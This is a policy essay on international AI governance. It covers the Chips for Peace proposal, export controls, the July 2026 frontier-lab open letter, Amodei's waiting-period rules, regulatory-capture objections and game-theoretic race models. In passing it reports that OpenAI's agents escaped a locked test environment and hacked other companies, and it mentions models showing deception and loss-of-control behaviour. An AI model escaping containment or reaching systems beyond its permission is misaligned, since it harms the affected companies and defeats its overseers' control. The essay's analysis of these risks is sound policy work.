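*Chips for Peace* (O'Keefe, 2024) is modeled on President Eisenhower's 1953 "Atoms for Peace" speech, which laid the foundation for international rules on nuclear energy and weapons. Under the proposal, members would regulate frontier AI at home, following common standards aimed only at catastrophic risks. They would share the benefits of safe models, especially with poorer countries that would otherwise gain little. They would also guard model weights against theft and control exports of chips and cloud computing to stop outsiders from undercutting these rules.

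If one member relaxed its rules to attract a company whose model had failed the common tests, the others could expel that country and cut it off from frontier chips and models. The company would then gain little by moving there. Members that kept the rules would receive benefits to compensate them for doing so.

The threat of expulsion works only if members control the supply of chips. When O'Keefe wrote, the United States and its democratic allies contributed more than 90% of the value of the chip supply chain. Taiwan's TSMC made 90% of advanced AI chips, using machines that only ASML could supply. But O'Keefe noted that China was trying to build an independent chip industry, and the threat would weaken if China succeeded.

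In *Cullen O'Keefe on "Chips for Peace"*, a podcast by Frazier, O'Keefe and Patja (2024), O'Keefe called it unrealistic, and possibly immoral, to expect other countries to cooperate without an incentive. These incentives could include subsidised access to frontier models, help with adapting them to local languages, and local data centres. A data centre that only runs models can be much smaller than one that trains them.

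A country that received weights or chips could leave the agreement and keep them, so O'Keefe wants benefit-sharing to be robust to defection. Hosted access meets this condition because the provider can withdraw it within hours. This makes a coding agent in an American data centre a convenient reward to offer, though the recipient cannot be sure of keeping it.

### Whether allies would believe the offer

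In June 2026 allied users lost Fable 5 because of a dispute between Washington and an American company. A country thinking of joining Chips for Peace would have to allow for more of this. It gains from membership if

(1 − q) × B − K > O

where B is the yearly value of frontier access, q is the share of that value that a member expects to lose to American cut-offs even if it keeps every rule, K is the yearly cost of the safety rules, and O is the value of the best alternative, such as open-weight models. If B is $10 billion, K is $1 billion and O is $6 billion, the country should join if q is below 30%. If better open-weight models raise O to $8 billion, q has to be below 10%.

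Fable 5 was offline for about 19 days, so one such shutdown a year would make q only about 5%. A long cut-off over an unrelated dispute would do far more harm, and no American law rules one out.

O'Keefe suggested that members might want procedures to check unilateral action by the most powerful states. After June, allies would probably want these procedures set out in detail. Congress could provide that a member loses access only for a listed breach, after notice, and with the agreement of a body that includes other members. It could also make any emergency suspension expire after a few weeks. Terms like these would make the trusted-partner status for allies that was discussed at the G7 in June more valuable.

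Local data centres would also reassure members, who could run open-weight models on the chips if Washington withdrew the closed ones. But this fallback would make expulsion a weaker deterrent. One compromise would be to keep the chips in the member's country and the weights of the strongest models with the provider. Allies could also threaten to stop cooperating on chip controls, which depend on the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan.

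Other proposals use access as a reward without requiring a treaty. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) recommended sorting countries into tiers and using chips to win deals with states that lean towards neither Washington nor Beijing. It warned that overly strict controls would cut American companies off from major markets, while loose ones would let chip smuggling to China continue. CNAS (2025), a Washington think tank, advised giving partners useful AI applications so they would feel less need for frontier computing of their own, which would have left those who accepted with nothing to fall back on in June.

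So far the United States has put into law mainly the part of O'Keefe's plan that denies inputs to outsiders. The November chip rule limits China's computing power, but the United States has no federal safety law for other countries to match and does not guarantee access to countries that adopt safety standards. China has meanwhile offered easier technology exports to members of its own AI organisation, without stating any safety conditions.

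### The July letter

On 28 July 2026, employees of the leading AI companies published an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*. They asked the US government to support international work on the technology and institutions that would let the world "deliberately pace the frontier" of automated AI research, but they did not ask anyone to slow down yet.

The open letter had 1,224 signatures a day after publication (Mowshowitz, *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*) and 1,324 a few days later (Willison, 2026). The signatories included Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta, and Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed the letter. A rough count on the first evening, using staff numbers from LinkedIn, put the share of employees who had signed at 9.8% for Anthropic, 3.3% for OpenAI and 1.9% for Google DeepMind.

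A week earlier OpenAI had disclosed that its agents had escaped a locked test environment and hacked at least two other companies, including Hugging Face. The signatories argued that no company or country could respond by slowing down alone because of race pressure, the push to cut safety work for fear that a rival will get ahead. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes a situation in which everyone may be safer if all slow down, but whoever slows down alone risks defeat. One OpenAI signatory pointed out that competitors that agree to slow down may also breach antitrust law, which is another reason to involve the government.

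The Center for AI Safety's *Internal Models Escape OpenAI and Anthropic* notes that any agreement would need a way for each party to check that the others were complying. Dean Ball of OpenAI thought the United States and China would be enough to start with. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned of human extinction from AI, called the letter too soft. He doubts that security measures and oversight would hold back a system that was improving itself.

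### Amodei's waiting period

*We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), published in September, went further than the letter and called for slowing down now. Amodei thinks a pause made little sense in 2023, because the models were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about deception or loss of control. Today's models do show such behaviour, so an extra year or two of study could greatly reduce the risk. Amodei asked companies to give outside evaluators employee-like access, democratic countries to limit the pace together, and the United States to seek an agreement with China. At the end of September, the companies signed a voluntary accord at the White House to police themselves.

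Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, set out principles for a law in November. One is a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model helps to build the next. After a company finished training such a model, its researchers would have to keep using the previous one for capabilities work while testers examined the new one. Amodei also wants the government to have the power to block training or releases.

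Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) contrasts this with the 60 to 90 days Amodei recommends and attributes the gap partly to investor pressure. Anthropic also delayed the first stage of training for its next model by at least six weeks, during which staff found and fixed over 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" when American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

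The waits would probably delay progress by less than their full length. If a new model makes research 1.2 times as fast, researchers who spend 60 days on the old one do work that would have taken 50 days on the new one, so the wait delays them by 10 days. The delay grows when each generation brings a bigger speed-up, which is when Amodei most wants a limit.

In *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, Gould and Bostock (2026) put the rule into the AI Futures Project's forecasting model. In the model, a 60-day wait delayed superintelligence by about four months and a 14-day wait by 37 days. Both fall far short of the extra year or two that Amodei hoped to gain. Häggström (2026) makes the same complaint more angrily in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*. If six more generations of Claude separate the start of self-improvement from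 dangerous capability, as Häggström supposes, six 14-day waits would add only 84 days, even if research stopped completely during each one.

China would not have to wait. If a Chinese laboratory is seven months behind, the average Epoch AI found, a four-month delay in America could use up more than half the lead. Amodei would address this by keeping export controls on chips, and Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Amodei backs three chip-control bills. Amodei's plan slows American companies through a shared rule and China by denying it chips.

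### The regulatory capture objection

Regulatory capture happens when companies shape the rules that govern them to suit themselves. *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) reports that David Sacks called Amodei's plan an obvious case of it. Sacks argues that big laboratories can absorb the fixed costs of compliance, especially when they sell a single family of models, but that these costs are too high for the many small custom models that businesses use. For example, if the required audits and evaluators cost $20 million a year, that would be 0.1% of revenue for a company with $20 billion in sales and 20% for one with $100 million.

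Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, objects that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares when its chief executive asked everyone to slow down. Karpf is willing to suppose that the chief executive's concern is genuine, but doesn't think the industry should set its own pace.

The waiting period is a poor tool for regulatory capture. Under Anthropic's version, a model has to wait only if it advances the frontier, not if it catches up, so most of the burden falls on the leader and none on a small company adapting an existing model. Audits and embedded evaluators fit Sacks's description better, unless the law exempts models without dangerous capabilities, as O'Keefe would. Safety advocates object to broad exemptions because users can download some smaller models and strip out their safeguards. Anthropic says it has never advocated banning open-weight models.

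In September, Sacks told the companies that they were free to slow down on their own and that product liability, not an approval regime, should discipline them (Constantin 2026, *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*). Amodei wants both liability and regulation. Liability makes companies pay only after the harm, and a company can't pay for a catastrophe that costs more than it owns. Liability also doesn't remove race pressure if companies think that falling behind will ruin them first. Eleven weeks after Amodei's September essay, Congress had passed no law of either kind.

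### The leader's choice in a race

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, built a simple model of how a lead affects caution. Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI, and each can gain speed by skimping on safety. The model uses these quantities:

- n is the number of teams.
- c is a team's capability, drawn at random between 0 and µ. A large µ means that skill matters more than corner-cutting.
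- s is the safety level a team chooses, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). It is also the probability that the team's AI works without disaster.
- e is enmity, from 0 to 1. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e.
- Δ is the leader's capability minus the follower's.

The team with the highest c − s wins. Suppose all the teams know each other's capabilities. To overtake a leader with safety level s, the follower must cut its own safety to just below s − Δ, and that is then its chance of success. If it stays behind, the leader succeeds with probability s and the follower values that at 1 − e. The follower therefore stays behind as long as

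s − Δ ≤ s × (1 − e)

which rearranges to s ≤ Δ ÷ e. The leader takes as many precautions as it can without tempting the follower to overtake, so it chooses s = Δ ÷ e, or complete safety if the lead is at least as large as the enmity.

With enmity of 0.5, a leader with a small lead of 0.1 chooses a safety level of 0.2, so the chance of disaster is 80%. If the lead is a large 0.4, the leader chooses 0.8 and the chance falls to 20%. The inputs are invented, but the results show how strongly a narrow lead discourages caution.

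The follower's enmity is what matters here, because a leader can take precautions when its rival would not much mind losing. Armstrong and colleagues suggest reducing enmity by building trust, sharing technology, merging projects or agreeing on common aims. O'Keefe's benefit-sharing would reduce it directly, because the countries that lose the race would gain more from the winner's success.

Withholding a tool widens the lead and gives the rival a grievance. In the table, withholding adds 0.05 to the lead and raises enmity from 0.5 to either 0.6 or 0.9.

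| Case | Lead | Enmity | Leader's safety |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Small lead, tool on sale | 0.10 | 0.5 | 0.20 |
| Small lead, tool withheld, mild resentment | 0.15 | 0.6 | 0.25 |
| Small lead, tool withheld, strong resentment | 0.15 | 0.9 | 0.17 |
| Large lead, tool on sale | 0.40 | 0.5 | 0.80 |
| Large lead, tool withheld, mild resentment | 0.45 | 0.6 | 0.75 |
| Large lead, tool withheld, strong resentment | 0.45 | 0.9 | 0.50 |

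Unless the leader would already choose complete safety, withholding makes it more cautious only if the lead grows by a larger percentage than the enmity. Adding 0.05 increases a narrow lead of 0.1 by 50%, but a comfortable lead of 0.4 by only 12.5%, so even a mild increase in enmity makes the comfortable leader less cautious. The model provides no way to measure how much enmity a real export ban causes.

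Cut-offs can also add competitors, because an ally may respond by building its own frontier model, though few allies can afford to. If µ and e are both 0.5, the average chance of disaster is 67% with two teams and 83% with five.

A waiting period is a safety measure that slows a company down. A leader acting alone can wait only as long as its lead allows, which is consistent with Anthropic choosing 14 days for itself and recommending 60 to 90 for everyone. If a law makes all the American companies wait equally, their scores fall together and none loses its place. The law would not bind China, so chip controls would have to preserve the lead over it, and the table shows the hostility they could provoke.

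### What rivals know about each other

Armstrong and colleagues found that information about capabilities can make a race more dangerous. With two teams, and µ and enmity (e) both at 0.5, the chance of disaster is 50% if neither team knows any team's capability, including its own, 78% if each team knows only its own, and 67% if both teams know both. Companies that keep their strongest models internal are closest to the second case, so publishing capabilities would reduce the danger in this example. With enmity at 1, publishing would make no difference.

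In 2024, Emery-Xu, Park and Trager modeled uncertainty and information in races between countries. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) studies two states deciding whether to pause work on superintelligence. The states race harder if they are sure superintelligence is possible, because the leader grows confident and the laggard desperate. Moderate uncertainty makes a mutual pause easier to sustain, and so does a smaller advantage for the winner. The last result gives a second reason to share benefits, since hoarding them raises the prize for winning and gives both sides more incentive to break a pause.

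*Racing to Ruin* (2026) models firms whose advances create a risk of disaster for all of them. When that risk is high relative to profits, each firm prefers to stop if and only if its rivals stop. In a prisoner's dilemma, by contrast, each player does better by carrying on whatever the other does. If firms want to stop together, reliable evidence that their rivals have stopped matters more than punishments. When monitoring is imperfect, the result is a war of attrition, in which each firm keeps going in the hope that its rivals will give up first.

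Evidence that a competitor is keeping its promises helps rivals slow down, but evidence of what its newest model can do may lead them to speed up. Embedded evaluators could confirm that a company is keeping its promises while keeping most information about its models' capabilities confidential. It is harder to issue a safety warning without also advertising what a model can do. Mythos Preview, for instance, alarmed Beijing but also spurred Chinese companies on. *When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals* (2026) examines this problem.

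### Coding tools sold to millions

The market for coding agents has no finish line or single winner, as the race model assumes a race does. Companies overtake each other every few months, customers switch, and a company in second place can still earn billions. Leading is therefore worth less than in the model, which should make it easier for companies to be cautious. The contest to automate AI research fits the model better, because each improvement there can speed up the next.

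Armstrong and colleagues also count only the winner's safety. With agents already in use, any developer's carelessness can do damage, as OpenAI's did at Hugging Face, and an open-weight model from a trailing company can help hackers long after a better one appears. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) reports that players take more risks when they fall behind. If real laboratories behave the same way, a ban that pushes a rival further back could make the leader safer but the rival more dangerous.

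Selling a coding agent changes what both the buyer and the seller can do, even though the model itself stays the same. The buyer's engineers work faster and may distil the model, while the seller earns money for more chips. Whether sales narrow or widen the seller's lead depends on who buys. A hospital's subscription funds the seller's research without helping any competitor, but a rival laboratory's subscription also helps the rival.

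Some safety work helps to sell the product, because customers want code without security holes and agents that don't delete their files. Other precautions reduce sales. Fable 5's stricter classifier, for example, gave the programmers it interrupted a reason to try a rival without one. Race pressure mainly discourages this second kind of precaution, which protects people other than the buyer.

The model also includes only competitors, not customers. Most people affected by a cut-off are not in the race. Withholding a released coding tool from them adds little to a lead that rests mostly on unreleased models, methods and chips, but it gives their governments a grievance, which counts as enmity in the model. Denying the tool to a laboratory that is training a competing AI model could extend the lead, though by less if the laboratory already has a close substitute.
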